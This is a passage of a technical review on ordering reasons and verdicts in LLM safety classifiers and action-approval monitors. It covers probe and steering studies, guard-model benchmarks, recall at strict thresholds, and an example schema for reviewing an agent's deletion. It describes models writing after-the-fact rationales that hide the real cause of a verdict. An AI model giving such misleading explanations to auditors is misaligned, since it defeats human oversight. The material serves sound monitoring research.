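|---|---|
| Words of the prompt only | 0.631 |
| Activations before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activations up to three-quarters of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Activations at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |

Until late in the reasoning, the activations contained hardly more information about the decision than the prompt did. But before the reasoning began, a probe on the activations could identify about half the time which of five kinds of help the conversation called for, compared with 20% by chance. The model seems to have represented the situation before it decided how to respond.

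Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a version of the model to output its decision immediately. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted this version's decisions with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a prediction from the words alone. The comparison shows what an early decision looks like in the activations. Fine-tuning changed the weights, so this isn't a test of the same weights with reasoning on and off. The original model was hardly usable with reasoning off, because it chose to speak in 98.9% of the cases where it should have stayed silent.

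The high score at the end of the reasoning calls for some caution because the model may have written down its decision by then, and the probe may only be detecting that text. The results through the reasoning come from 196 cases and four positions. The probes also found a modest early signal in full conversations, rather than the short excerpts used in the main test.

To measure the effect of the reasons themselves, Mendi and Bent cut the model's reasoning off halfway, which changed 27.7% of its decisions. Replacing all the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%, mostly towards speaking, which is what the model usually does when it doesn't reason. They use the difference of 12.6 percentage points to estimate how much the content of the first half contributed. Much of the raw effect came from disrupting the format, so an experiment that only deletes a rationale can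 exaggerate its influence.

Ke and colleagues found that the timing depends on the kind of error. They looked at needless tool calls, where no available tool fits the request, and omitted calls, where the model fails to use a tool it needs. They measured average precision, which is high when the cases a detector ranks as most suspicious are errors.

When Qwen3-4B reasoned first, the detector's average precision for needless calls rose from 0.083 at the end of the prompt to 0.676 at the end of the reasoning. For omitted calls, it was already about 0.83 at the end of the prompt and rose to 0.948. With reasoning off, the detector predicted needless calls almost perfectly from the prompt, with an average precision of 0.99. Reasoning made needless calls rarer, and average precision falls when errors become rarer, which may explain part of the drop from 0.99 to 0.083. Rarity can't explain the rise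 during the reasoning, because the errors are the same at both points.

### Following the choice as it changes

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked decisions more directly. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze, where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and measured how likely it was to choose each of the four possible moves.

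In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave an average probability of 35% to the move it eventually made, not far above the 25% expected by chance. In the last quarter, the average was 92%. The model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling. These changes weren't always improvements, and only 14 of the 682 changes came with a change in whether the model correctly answered questions about the current state of the maze.

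The preference typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, so the second half usually came after the decision. A person reading along would not have known when the preference settled. In 752 of the 753 cases where the text explicitly committed to a move, the preference had settled before that commitment, typically by more than 500 tokens. One piece of reasoning can therefore contain both text that shaped the decision and text that followed it.

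Okcu and colleagues then altered the reasoning. When they inserted the beginning of the reasoning from a different position in the maze, the model gave the move that belonged to the inserted text a probability of 60% to 67%, and its original move 13% to 17%. In another test, they added one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. This always changed the preferred move when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, and changed it in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed it in 9.6% of cases.

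Changing the activations had much less effect. Steering up to 12 consecutive reasoning tokens produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random change to the activations. Yet a probe could predict from those same tokens how decided the model was. The inserted reasoning is a better test of whether earlier text affects the choice than the added sentence is, because the added sentence states an answer instead of giving a reason, and the model may simply have followed the suggestion.

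### Reconciling the results

Differences between tasks explain much of the disagreement, since three of the studies included the same model, gpt-oss-20b, and got different results. Esakkiraja and colleagues could accurately predict its tool decisions before it reasoned. Cox and colleagues could predict its answers to the anachronism questions but did considerably worse on their other three tasks. In the maze study, the model's preferred move kept changing until about halfway through the reasoning.

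Qwen3-4B also seems to have decided about tools early in one study and late in another, but the studies measured different things. Esakkiraja and colleagues predicted whether the model would call a tool across requests that did and didn't suit the available tools. Knowing whether a tool is suitable makes that much easier to predict. In Ke and colleagues' test of needless calls, no tool was ever suitable, so the probe had to predict when the model would call one anyway. The model may detect early that a tool doesn't fit and still decide during the reasoning whether to use it.

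Training also affects whether the written reasons drive the decision, but training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that they will. Mendi and Bent's fine-tuning moved the point at which the model decides to the end of the prompt, before it writes any reasons. Steering worked on Cox and colleagues' ordinary models but barely affected the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, which might suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues successfully steered the tool decisions of two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B.

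Reasons written before the verdict can influence it, but how much they do depends on the case. In the earlier notation, the rationale r matters only if the verdict's probability, p(v|x,r), changes with r. In the flatmate example, the two rationales led to very different chances of "unsafe". For a crude death threat, two different rationales might lead to chances of 99% and 98%. The model would then give almost the same verdicts in either field order, and the rationale would mostly justify them rather than cause them.

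None of these studies tested a moderation schema. Their models also usually wrote more than the one or two sentences typical of a rationale field, which could give the text more influence on the decision. A team can test its own system by replacing the rationale in a reasons-first output with one that supports the other verdict, then having the model regenerate the verdict. Repeating the test with neutral filler of the same length would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the format.

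It may be hard to train a model to rely more on its reasons. Mendi and Bent tried rewarding a model for correct decisions that changed when they cut its reasoning short. In three training runs, the effect of the reasoning's content was 6 to 11 percentage points, no higher than the 12.6 points before training. They suggest that the model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning, regardless of its content.

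### What an auditor can learn from reasons written after the verdict

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "faithful". An explanation is causally faithful if the decision depends on it, and explanatorily faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached the decision. Reasons written after the verdict can't be causally faithful, but they can still be explanatorily faithful. For example, if a moderation model labelled the flatmate message "unsafe" because of the words about taste, a later rationale that mentions those words is accurate.

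But a false rationale can look just as good as a true one. The flatmate example showed that a verdict makes matching reasons more likely, so agreement between the two fields is weak evidence that the reasons are true.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime. The models tended to answer immediately and, when they were wrong, to support the answer with false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. These models are old, but auditors can still use this method by checking each factual claim in a rationale in a new conversation that doesn't include the earlier verdict.

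To test whether explanations describe what affected a decision, Siegel and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the new word. In one case, adding "exultantly" to a sentence about a class enjoying a field trip changed the answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", and the explanation mentioned the word. In another, describing a building as "greyish" changed the answer, but the explanation didn't mention it.

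They ran this test on 75 models, with the explanation placed either before or after the answer. Larger models in the same family generally gave more faithful explanations, and this was also true of the Qwen2.5 models when they answered first. When models were matched on how often they mentioned words that had made no difference, the larger ones mentioned more of the words that had made one. A rationale written after the verdict can therefore carry information about the decision. Models were also more confident in their answers when they explained first, much as giving reasons narrowed the spread of the judges' scores.

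The test only checks whether the word appears, so an explanation that calls the word irrelevant still counts as mentioning it. The questions were also about common sense, where the real reason for an answer is often the one that sounds best. Siegel and colleagues warn that good results on such questions may not carry over to cases where the real reason would look bad if stated, which are the cases an auditor would worry about most.

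### Testing the quoted evidence

When a rationale quotes the input, an auditor can hide the quoted words and ask for the verdict again. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, did this with outputs that always began with the label, followed by quoted evidence and an explanation. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on sentence pairs, fact-checking and hate speech, using English texts and translations into four other languages. Here are some of the shares of labels that changed when they masked the evidence:

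| Task | Qwen, English text and explanation | Qwen, Hindi text and explanation | Qwen, Hindi text, English explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 65.7% | 71.9% | 46.1% |
| Fact-checking | 27.1% | 57.9% | 10.1% |
| Hate speech | 65.1% | 61.6% | 56.7% |

On fact-checking in English, masking the quoted evidence left the label unchanged almost three times out of four. An unchanged label shows only that the quoted words weren't necessary. They might still have played a part, because the text may have contained a second passage that was enough on its own. A changed label isn't conclusive either, since masking can leave a text that makes little sense.

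The last two columns compare results on identical Hindi texts. Asking for the explanation in English changed the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it led the model to quote evidence that the label depended on less. The same happened for both models in every task and language, and 19 of the 24 differences were statistically clear.

One example is a hateful message in Chinese. When Llama explained its label in Chinese, it quoted the slur, and masking that quote changed the label. When it explained the label in English, it left out the slur and quoted the more general hostility, and masking that quote did not change the label. A moderator who read only the English explanation would have seen a sensible account of the message but not learned which word probably decided its label.

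Banerjee and colleagues also had Qwen write the explanation before the evidence, with both still after the label, in all three tasks and four non-English languages. The selected evidence stayed much the same, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.78 between the two orders (identical selections would score 1). None of the differences in the other measures was statistically clear.

An auditor who has only a verdict-first log can use its rationale as a list of things to test. If the rationale for the flatmate message cites the words "without a taste", the auditor can delete them and run the message again. If the verdict changes to "safe", the deleted words probably affected the original verdict. If it stays "unsafe", the auditor can remove only the mention of the flatmate's trouble sleeping, then remove both details together, in case either one alone was enough to trigger the verdict.

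## Should a safety classifier give its label before its reasons?

For a small classifier that applies a fixed policy to short messages, giving the label first costs little or no accuracy, and it can help a great deal when the system can tolerate very few false alarms. Giving the reasons first looks more useful when the policy is new to the model or takes several steps to apply. Most of this evidence comes from experiments that removed the reasons rather than changing their position. One study ran the same safety classifier in both orders and found that the better order depended on how the developers had trained it.

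### Three designs

A guard model is a classifier that screens the messages people send to a chatbot, the chatbot's replies, or both. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, is a language model of about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to write its verdict directly. Most later guards followed this design, as Na notes in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026). A label-only guard answers almost at once, and software can read the probability the guard assigns to "unsafe" and block only the messages above a chosen threshold. But the guard gives auditors no explanation to check.

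In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained safety classifiers to write their reasons before the label, using 127,000 examples with 460,000 reasoning steps. Each message is delayed while the classifier writes its reasons, but the operator gets reasons that could have affected the label.

Other guards give the label before the reasons. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard from Alibaba that starts with a code for "safe" or for one of 28 kinds of risk. Software can act on that first token and its probability, with a separate threshold for each risk. The guard then writes an explanation only when someone needs it, for example in an audit.

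OmniGuard, which screens text, images, video and audio, probably also gives its label first. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) list its output as a label, the violated categories and a critique, and their template for the larger models that wrote the training critiques uses the same order. But they also call the critique an "intermediate representation" of the decision, which would fit better if it came before the label, so their description doesn't settle the order.

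### The case for reasoning first

Liu and colleagues' largest guard, with 8 billion parameters, beat Llama Guard 3 by about 21 F1 points on average over 13 benchmarks. The two guards also had different training data, so the reasoning may explain only part of that gap. Liu and colleagues' guard beat GPT-4o by about 6 points even when GPT-4o reasoned first, which suggests that training on the task matters a lot.

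Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, made a closer comparison at NVIDIA. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on one safety dataset, with and without reasoning before the label. They then tested it on standard benchmarks and on custom policies supplied in the prompt. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

| Training and output | Standard benchmarks | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
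| Label only | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Reasons first | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Reasons first, 5,000 training examples | 84.2 | 87.1 |
| Reasons first, one sentence | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Trained both ways, used label-only | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Trained both ways, used reasons-first | 84.6 | 86.8 |

Giving the reasons before the label raised scores by about one point on the standard benchmarks and three on the custom policies. Nearly all of the three-point gain came from CoSA, where the score rose from 81.8 to 88.2. CoSA's policies can contradict what the guard learned in training, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. The score on the other custom-policy set, which included bans on financial and tax advice, rose by only half a point.

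The reasoning guard matched its full-data score with 5,000 examples. When Sreedhar and colleagues trained it on 500 examples, repeated for 50 rounds, it reached 82.8 on the standard benchmarks. This makes reasoning attractive to a team with few labelled cases, but the main comparison doesn't show that label-only training needs more examples, because it includes no label-only guard trained on 5,000. Na trained a label-only guard on a quarter of GuardReasoner's data, roughly 32,000 examples, and it came within about 0.6 points of the smallest GuardReasoner model trained on all of it.

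The way Sreedhar and colleagues obtained the reasoning may limit its value. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, the correct label for each example and asked it to explain why the label was right, then filtered out explanations that mentioned being given the label. A guard trained on this text writes its reasons before its label, but it has learned from reasons that DeepSeek-R1 wrote after seeing the label.

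Full reasoning, at about 300 tokens, increased the average time per item by 171%. One sentence of reasoning, at about 15 tokens, increased it by 35%. The single sentence did just as well on the standard benchmarks, but it lost most of the gain from full reasoning on custom policies.

### Taking the reasoning out of one model

Na's experiment is the most direct challenge to reasoning guards. Na fine-tuned one version of Llama-3.2-1B to write its reasoning and then the verdict, and another to write only the verdict. Both versions were trained on GuardReasoner's data with the same optimizer and number of training rounds. Over three runs each, the reasoning version averaged an F1 of 81.35 and the verdict-only version 81.42.

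Even with further training, the released GuardReasoner model of the same size scored 82.05, only 0.63 points above the label-only version. On T5, an older and smaller type of language model, adding reasoning lowered the score from 80.02 to 72.97. Na gives this result less weight because such models may be unusually prone to build on their own mistakes when they generate long text.

Na also trained LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters. It reads the whole input in both directions and passes the result to a simple classifier, without generating any text. It scored 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation. This shows that a guard can do well without reasoning, but it doesn't show that reasoning does harm, because LeanGuard differs from the Llama guard in other ways too.

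To test whether the reasoning affected the verdict, Na had a reasoning guard write its reasoning several times for each input and took a majority vote. The verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. A guard that called the flatmate message unsafe 62% of the time would depart from its own majority verdict 38% of the time, so the guard can be that uncertain about only a few items in these benchmarks.

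Na concludes that the reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the guard has already reached. But the verdicts would also be stable if the reasons caused them and the guard wrote similar reasons each time. If a user asks for a bomb recipe, for example, the guard will probably write "this requests a weapon" in every sample. The replacement test described earlier would distinguish between these two explanations.

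*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), a follow-up on images and text, compared a label-only guard, ResponseGuard, with a reasoning guard. ResponseGuard was slightly better at spotting harmful replies (77.3 against 76.6) and worse at spotting harmful prompts (75.9 against 78.7). Most of the gap on prompts came from items with images. The guards were built on different models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either.

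ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds per verdict, while the reasoning guard took about 10 seconds. This 150-fold difference is much larger than NVIDIA's 171% increase, probably because Na timed single verdicts on one graphics card, while NVIDIA averaged over many items processed together on eight cards.

At that speed, a guard can check a chatbot's reply after every sentence. ResponseGuard stopped 95% of harmful replies before they finished, typically 7% of the way through. At the same threshold, it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless replies, far too many for most products.

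### Why a more accurate guard can catch fewer harmful messages

A service with a million harmless messages a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them even at a false-positive rate of 1%. Operators therefore often raise the threshold until false alarms are rare, then measure recall, the share of harmful messages the classifier still catches.

Here is an invented example with 10 harmful and 200 harmless messages. The table counts how many get each probability of "unsafe" from a label-only guard and from a guard that reasons first:

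| Probability of "unsafe" | Label only: harmful | Label only: harmless | Reasons first: harmful | Reasons first: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 to 0.69 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Below 0.50 | 2 | 188 | 1 | 194 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the reasons-first guard makes 7 mistakes and the label-only guard makes 14. The reasons-first guard misses one harmful message and flags six harmless ones.

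Now suppose the operator allows a false-positive rate of 1%, which is two harmless messages. With a threshold of 0.70, the label-only guard meets this limit and still catches seven of the ten harmful messages. The reasons-first guard cannot meet it without missing every harmful message, because its six false alarms have the same score as the nine harmful messages it caught.

In practice, scores are rarely exactly tied, so software could still rank a message that gets 0.9991 above one that gets 0.9987. But the order of scores near 1 is only weakly related to which messages are harmful. Stretching the scale wouldn't help, because recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, which stretching doesn't change.

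LLM judges that gave their reasons first lost information about close decisions in the same way. Without a rationale, a guard might give the flatmate message a probability of 0.62 and a crude death threat 0.97, but after it writes a rationale that points out the danger, both scores may be close to 1.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Reasoning's Razor*. To score a message without reasoning, they ended the prompt with an open JSON "classification" field and read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token. To score it with reasoning, they had the model write its reasoning before they added the field.

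Reasoning generally raised the accuracy of a Llama-3-8B guard fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's data, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the guard's recall was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Recall was also lower with reasoning for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model used without fine-tuning, at 16.8% compared with 30.6% without it. On the XSTest dataset, the fine-tuned guard with reasoning caught 97.4% of harmful replies at its default threshold, but none at the threshold that kept false positives to 1%. XSTest has 446 replies in all, so a 1% limit allows at most four false alarms, and a few confident mistakes are enough to exceed it.

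Na's results agree. At the same limit, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items, while the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Those two guards have different architectures, so Chegini and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that reasoning causes the difference. In the image study, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1.

Chegini and colleagues also stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the probability of an "unsafe" verdict. For one harmless message, it rose from 9% to 99%. Without reasoning, the guard would presumably have let the message through. On average, the probability rose steadily in messages that became false alarms. Some rise was inevitable because the researchers selected cases that ended with a high probability.

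This result is hard to reconcile with Na's claim that the verdict is fixed before the reasoning begins, but both could be correct. Na's evidence includes a probe whose average confidence in "harmful" stayed at about 0.67 throughout, and an average can stay flat while individual cases move up and down.

The threshold problem has partial remedies. Chegini and colleagues averaged the scores from the two modes in a related task, checking whether an answer is faithful to its source. On questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% limit was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average. These questions were an exception to the main pattern, because the model already produced few false alarms when it reasoned. In safety classification, telling the model to write "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on one dataset,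 but the model without reasoning still did better over all the datasets.

Some APIs don't provide token probabilities, and a "confidence" field in the output is a poor replacement for them. When QwQ-32B output a confidence score from 0 to 100, average recall at the strict limit was 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without, and it was zero on several datasets. Models tend to repeat a few scores, which creates ties.

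### Moving the reasons instead of removing them

All the comparisons so far removed the reasoning rather than moving it after the label. YuFeng-XGuard gives its label in its first token, so the label is the same whether the model stops there or goes on to explain. With the same weights and prompt, a label-first guard is therefore as accurate as a label-only guard.

They can differ if developers train them differently. In the earlier notation, with v now the label, a label-first guard learns to increase

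log p(v|x) + log p(r|x,v).

A label-only guard learns only from the first term. The second term can't affect a label that the guard has already written, but training on it adjusts the same weights, which might improve later labels.

Two results suggest that training on reasons improves a classifier's labels even when it doesn't write the reasons first. Zhu and colleagues found that training OmniGuard on critiques as well as labels, rather than on labels alone, raised average F1 by about one to two points on each of the four kinds of input. The label-only version was also less accurate on two of three tests that combined media, where the danger may lie in the combination, as with "I want to fly" next to a photo of someone on a roof. If OmniGuard does write its label first, the critiques can only have helped through training. NVIDIA's guard trained both with and without reasons scored 84.7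 when it wrote no reasons, compared with 83.2 for the guard trained only without them.

Lin, Liu and colleagues ran the actual order swap. They trained a version of YuFeng-XGuard on 2 million examples and had it either label first or explain first. They then gave it reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct labels and categories but not good explanations, and repeated the test. These are the F1 scores:

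| Test set | Before: label first | Before: reasons first | After: label first | After: reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 78.5 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Responses | 80.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 80.9 |
| Multilingual prompts | 76.3 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Multilingual responses | 78.5 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| Attack prompts | 93.7 | 92.5 | 93.8 | 94.1 |
| Responses to attacks | 83.8 | 82.1 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
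| Safe-completion prompts | 89.3 | 88.6 | 89.9 | 90.5 |
| Safe-completion responses | 53.9 | 53.2 | 54.9 | 54.8 |

Before reinforcement learning, the guard did better with the label first on all eight sets, by 1.4 points on average. Afterwards, it did better with the reasons first on six sets, and by 0.5 points on average over all eight. The original training format put the label first, so the guard may initially have done worse with the reasons first simply because that order was unfamiliar. Rubrik's name-sorting model had the same difficulty when a schema changed its field order.

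Giving reasons first helped most on multilingual prompts, where the gain was 2.9 points. Some of the guard's training explanations began by translating the message, and doing this before choosing a label may have helped. This is far from certain, because the gain on multilingual responses was only 0.3 points. Lin, Liu and colleagues released the label-first version without reinforcement learning, mainly because it is faster and simpler.

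This is the only experiment in these guard studies that swaps the order of the label and the reasons. It reports F1 at one threshold per task, so it doesn't show how the order affects recall under a strict limit on false positives. None of the teams trained label-only, label-first and reasons-first guards on the same data, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from learning from reasons and how much comes from writing them before the label.

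### Harder policies and larger models

Na's results come from small guards and familiar tasks. Even when LeanGuard could read only 512 tokens, it matched the smallest GuardReasoner model, because most benchmark items are short or reveal the problem early. A single weighted sum of LeanGuard's internal activations separated harmful from harmless items with an AUROC of 0.926, which leaves little for reasoning to improve. Na expects reasoning to help with policies that have several steps, combine rules or require looking something up, but the benchmarks don't test these.

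For example, a rule covering the sleeping tablets might forbid advice on hiding medicine in drinks unless a carer is following a doctor's plan. The guard would have to identify the hidden dose, then check whether the user is a carer and whether there is a plan. Any one of these facts could change the label.

The best evidence on larger general models comes from two tests that Lin, Liu and colleagues built. One added shopping rules, such as a ban on selling hunting tools. The other widened or narrowed existing risk categories. They compared general Qwen3 models with and without reasoning, plus two guards:

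| Model | F1, new shopping rules | F1, changed categories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 49 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 92 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 81 | 66 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 95 | 77 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 77 | 67 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, label first | 91 | 75 |

Reasoning helped both Qwen3 models on both tests, and it helped the smaller one a great deal. The score of 66 is weaker than it looks, because Qwen3-32B caught 95% of the violations in that test but half of what it flagged was harmless. If half the items were violations, a guard that flagged everything would score 67.

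YuFeng-XGuard nearly matched the reasoning models while writing its label first. It had been trained to follow new rules, using artificial policies under which the same text could be allowed or forbidden. A general model without that training seems to need written reasoning to apply an unfamiliar policy. YuFeng-XGuard's developers also designed the tests, so an outside test might show a larger gap between it and the reasoning models.

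The general models in this comparison have at most 32 billion parameters. None of these studies tests whether a current frontier model loses recall at strict thresholds when it reasons first, or whether it needs the reasoning to apply a complicated policy.

### Explanations on request

In one of YuFeng-XGuard's shopping examples, a user asks for selling points for a mousetrap that can catch weasels. The guard flags the request under the new rules with a probability of 0.67, then explains that selling traps for wild animals could break wildlife laws. The explanation covers only the reasons for the label and doesn't show that the guard assigned a third of the probability to other labels, so a reviewer also needs to see the probability. The guard blocks this request at the 0.5 threshold that the developers use for prompts, but would let it through at the 0.8 threshold they use for responses.

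Some newer guards are designed to keep the benefits of reasoning without writing it out. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, first trained a guard on written reasons, then gradually replaced them with six steps of internal computation. The guard, CoLaGuard, matched GuardReasoner's average F1 and ran 12.9 times faster, but it produces no written reasons for an auditor to read.

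*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes LR-Guard, which also reasons internally. Its JSON gives a label and the words that made the prompt unsafe, and it can reconstruct a written line of reasoning on request. These reconstructions closely resemble the reasoning of the larger system that trained it, with similarity scores of 0.83 to 0.89. That makes them plausible, but the guard could imitate the larger system's reasoning and still have decided on other grounds. The quoted words are easier to check, using the deletion test described earlier.

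## How should a schema be ordered when the decision affects safety?

When a decision depends on several facts or rules, the verdict should usually come after the evidence and findings. When a classifier applies a familiar policy in one step, or a system relies on a finely tuned score, the label can come first. Either way, separate software should check the result before the system acts on it.

The evidence for these design choices varies. A choice counts as tested if an experiment changed it and measured the result, as inferred if it follows from related experiments or from how models generate text, and as untested if it rests only on engineering judgment. Putting reasons before the decision has been tested on puzzles and some labelling tasks, with mixed results. For approving an agent's actions, the choice is inferred, because the experiments that swapped the order have so far used other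 tasks.

### A schema for approving an agent's action

Take the assistant that wants to delete record 2213 after a search returned two people called Ana Silva. Suppose a second model reviews the call before it runs, under a policy with two rules. The user must have asked for the action, and the target of a permanent action must be certain. The reviewing model could return this:

```json
{
  "evidence": [
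    {"source": "user", "quote": "Delete Ana Silva's record."},
    {"source": "search", "quote": "2 results: 1041, 2213"}
  ],
  "findings": {
    "user_asked": {
      "explanation": "The user asked for a deletion under this name.",
      "result": "met"
    },
    "target_certain": {
      "explanation": "Two records match, and the user did not choose one.",
      "result": "unclear"
    }
  },
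  "missing_information": ["Which Ana Silva the user means"],
  "verdict": "escalate",
  "confidence": "high"
}
```

The quotes come first so that the findings can depend on them. Software can also check that each quote appears word for word in its source. The choice to put quotes first is inferred, and GPT-4's worse performance when it quoted before labelling is evidence against it. Those losses may have arisen because quoting anything already implied a label, so the approval schema asks for passages relevant to the rules whether they support or oppose the action. That way, a safe action has quotes too. Nobody has tested whether this solves the problem. Jo cites related work in which models' performance fell by more than 30% when premises came in a different order from the reasoning steps that used them. That work changed the order of the input, so it only indirectly supports putting evidence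 before findings.

The findings come next, one for each rule. This is an inference from Lin's labelling test, in which a required field before the label raised accuracy for every model that had room to improve. Each rule has its own required key because a model could leave a rule out of a list, and Anthropic's schemas can't set a list's minimum length above one. Within each finding, the explanation comes before the result, since lock-in applies to these small verdicts as well as to the final one. A policy with forty rules would need a very large schema, and large schemas make smaller models much less accurate. It would be better to include only the rules that apply to the tool in question, or to split the rules between calls.

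The missing-information field comes before the verdict so that the model can record a gap before deciding, though this placement is untested. The field can be an empty list. OpenAI's guide warns that a model tries to fill in the schema even when the input doesn't fit it, which can lead to invented values, and suggests telling the model when to return empty values.

The verdict can be "approve", "deny" or "escalate" (pass the decision to a person). With only the first two options, constrained decoding would force the model to approve or deny even when the findings were unclear. Software can also compute a verdict from the findings: deny if the action breaks any rule, escalate if any result is unclear, and otherwise approve. If the two verdicts differ, the system should escalate. This cross-check is untested, and it can't catch an error that the findings and the model's verdict share.

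Confidence comes last because it describes the verdict. Written confidence scores did badly at ranking messages in the safety-classifier experiments, so the field should only make the system more cautious, for example by turning an approval into an escalation when confidence is "low". The example uses words rather than numbers because Anthropic's structured outputs don't enforce numerical limits, so a field meant to run from 0 to 1 could contain 87. OpenAI's and Google's support such limits.

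No field is named "reasoning" because Claude may refuse to fill in such a field. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal arrives as a normal response, without an error, and its content may be empty. The software must therefore not run the action if the verdict is missing.

Claude may also change the capitalization of a label. If the code runs the action unless the verdict is exactly "deny", a verdict of "Deny" would let the action through. If the code runs the action only when the verdict is exactly "approve", a change in capitalization would at worst block a safe action.

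### The same schema with the verdict first

Here is how the same review might look with the fields reversed:

```json
{
  "verdict": "approve",
  "confidence": "high",
  "missing_information": [],
  "findings": {
    "target_certain": {
      "result": "met",
      "explanation": "2213 has no orders, so it is the likely target."
    },
    "user_asked": {
      "result": "met",
      "explanation": "The user asked for a deletion under this name."
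    }
  },
  "evidence": [
    {"source": "search", "quote": "2 results: 1041, 2213"},
    {"source": "user", "quote": "Delete Ana Silva's record."}
  ]
}
```

Both outputs are invented, and a capable model might well escalate in either order. But once the model has written "approve", it becomes less likely to report a missing fact or an "unclear" result, because either would contradict its verdict. The second search result still appears among the quotes, but at the bottom of an object that otherwise supports the deletion.

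A token limit can also cut the output short, leaving a reasons-first object with no verdict, or a verdict-first object with an approval that has little or nothing to support it. Software that reads fields as they arrive could act on that approval.

### When the label can come first

Putting reasons before a one-step label often improves accuracy little. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) compared the two orders on true-or-false fact-checking, using the AVeriTeC dataset. Moving the justification before the verdict lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 89.5% to 88.0%, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 69.7% to 72.5% and the diffusion model LLaDA-8B's from 86.2% to 89.0%. The paper calls this minimal sensitivity and attributes it to the simplicity of the task. A safety team might still care about a gain of almost three points, so it should measure the difference on its own data.

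Speed is another reason. A permanent deletion can usually wait ten seconds for a review, but a filter that checks a chatbot's reply after every sentence can't. OpenAI's API can generate a reply and return moderation scores for the input and output in the same request. The scores don't stop the model from replying, so the developer's software has to check them before it shows the reply or acts on it.

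The best-tested case for leaving out the reasons is a system with a strict threshold, since written reasons pushed scores toward 0 or 1 and reduced recall at low false-positive rates. The threshold itself follows from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that an action is unsafe, M the cost of letting an unsafe action run and F the cost of stopping a safe one. Stopping the action is cheaper on average when

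p · M > (1 − p) · F, which means p > F / (F + M).

If allowing an unsafe action is 19 times as bad as stopping a safe one, the system should stop any action whose estimated probability of being unsafe is above 1/20, or 5%. This works only if the estimates are calibrated, so that about 5% of the actions given a probability of 0.05 are unsafe.

### Layouts that combine both orders

A reasoning model can think first and then fill in an object that puts the verdict first, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does in Groq's example. Thinking uses extra tokens, which Anthropic bills as output and counts toward the token limit even when the API doesn't return the thinking text. A forced tool call can switch thinking off, so the developer should check that it is on for the request.

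YuFeng-XGuard uses another layout, in which the model gives a label first and writes reasons only when an auditor asks for them. This keeps the label fast and preserves its probability, but the reasons come too late to improve the label.

Two separate calls can combine a fast check with a careful one. The first returns only a score, and the system sends doubtful actions to a second call that gives its reasons first. With Na's timings of 68 milliseconds and 10 seconds, sending 5% of actions to the second call would bring the average to about 0.57 seconds. The price is that the fast check can wrongly clear an unsafe action by itself. If it clears 2% of unsafe actions, and the second call approves 10% of the rest, the share that runs is

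0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.8%.

The second call shouldn't see the first call's label. GPT-4.1 corrected about half as many wrong labels when it could see the old one.

A single output can also contain a provisional verdict, then reasons, then a final verdict. The danger is that the first verdict anchors the last. In the flatmate example, a consistent model that had written "safe" had only a 16% chance of writing the rationale that points out the danger, down from 60%. Even if its final verdict depended on nothing but that rationale, the chance of ending with "unsafe" would be

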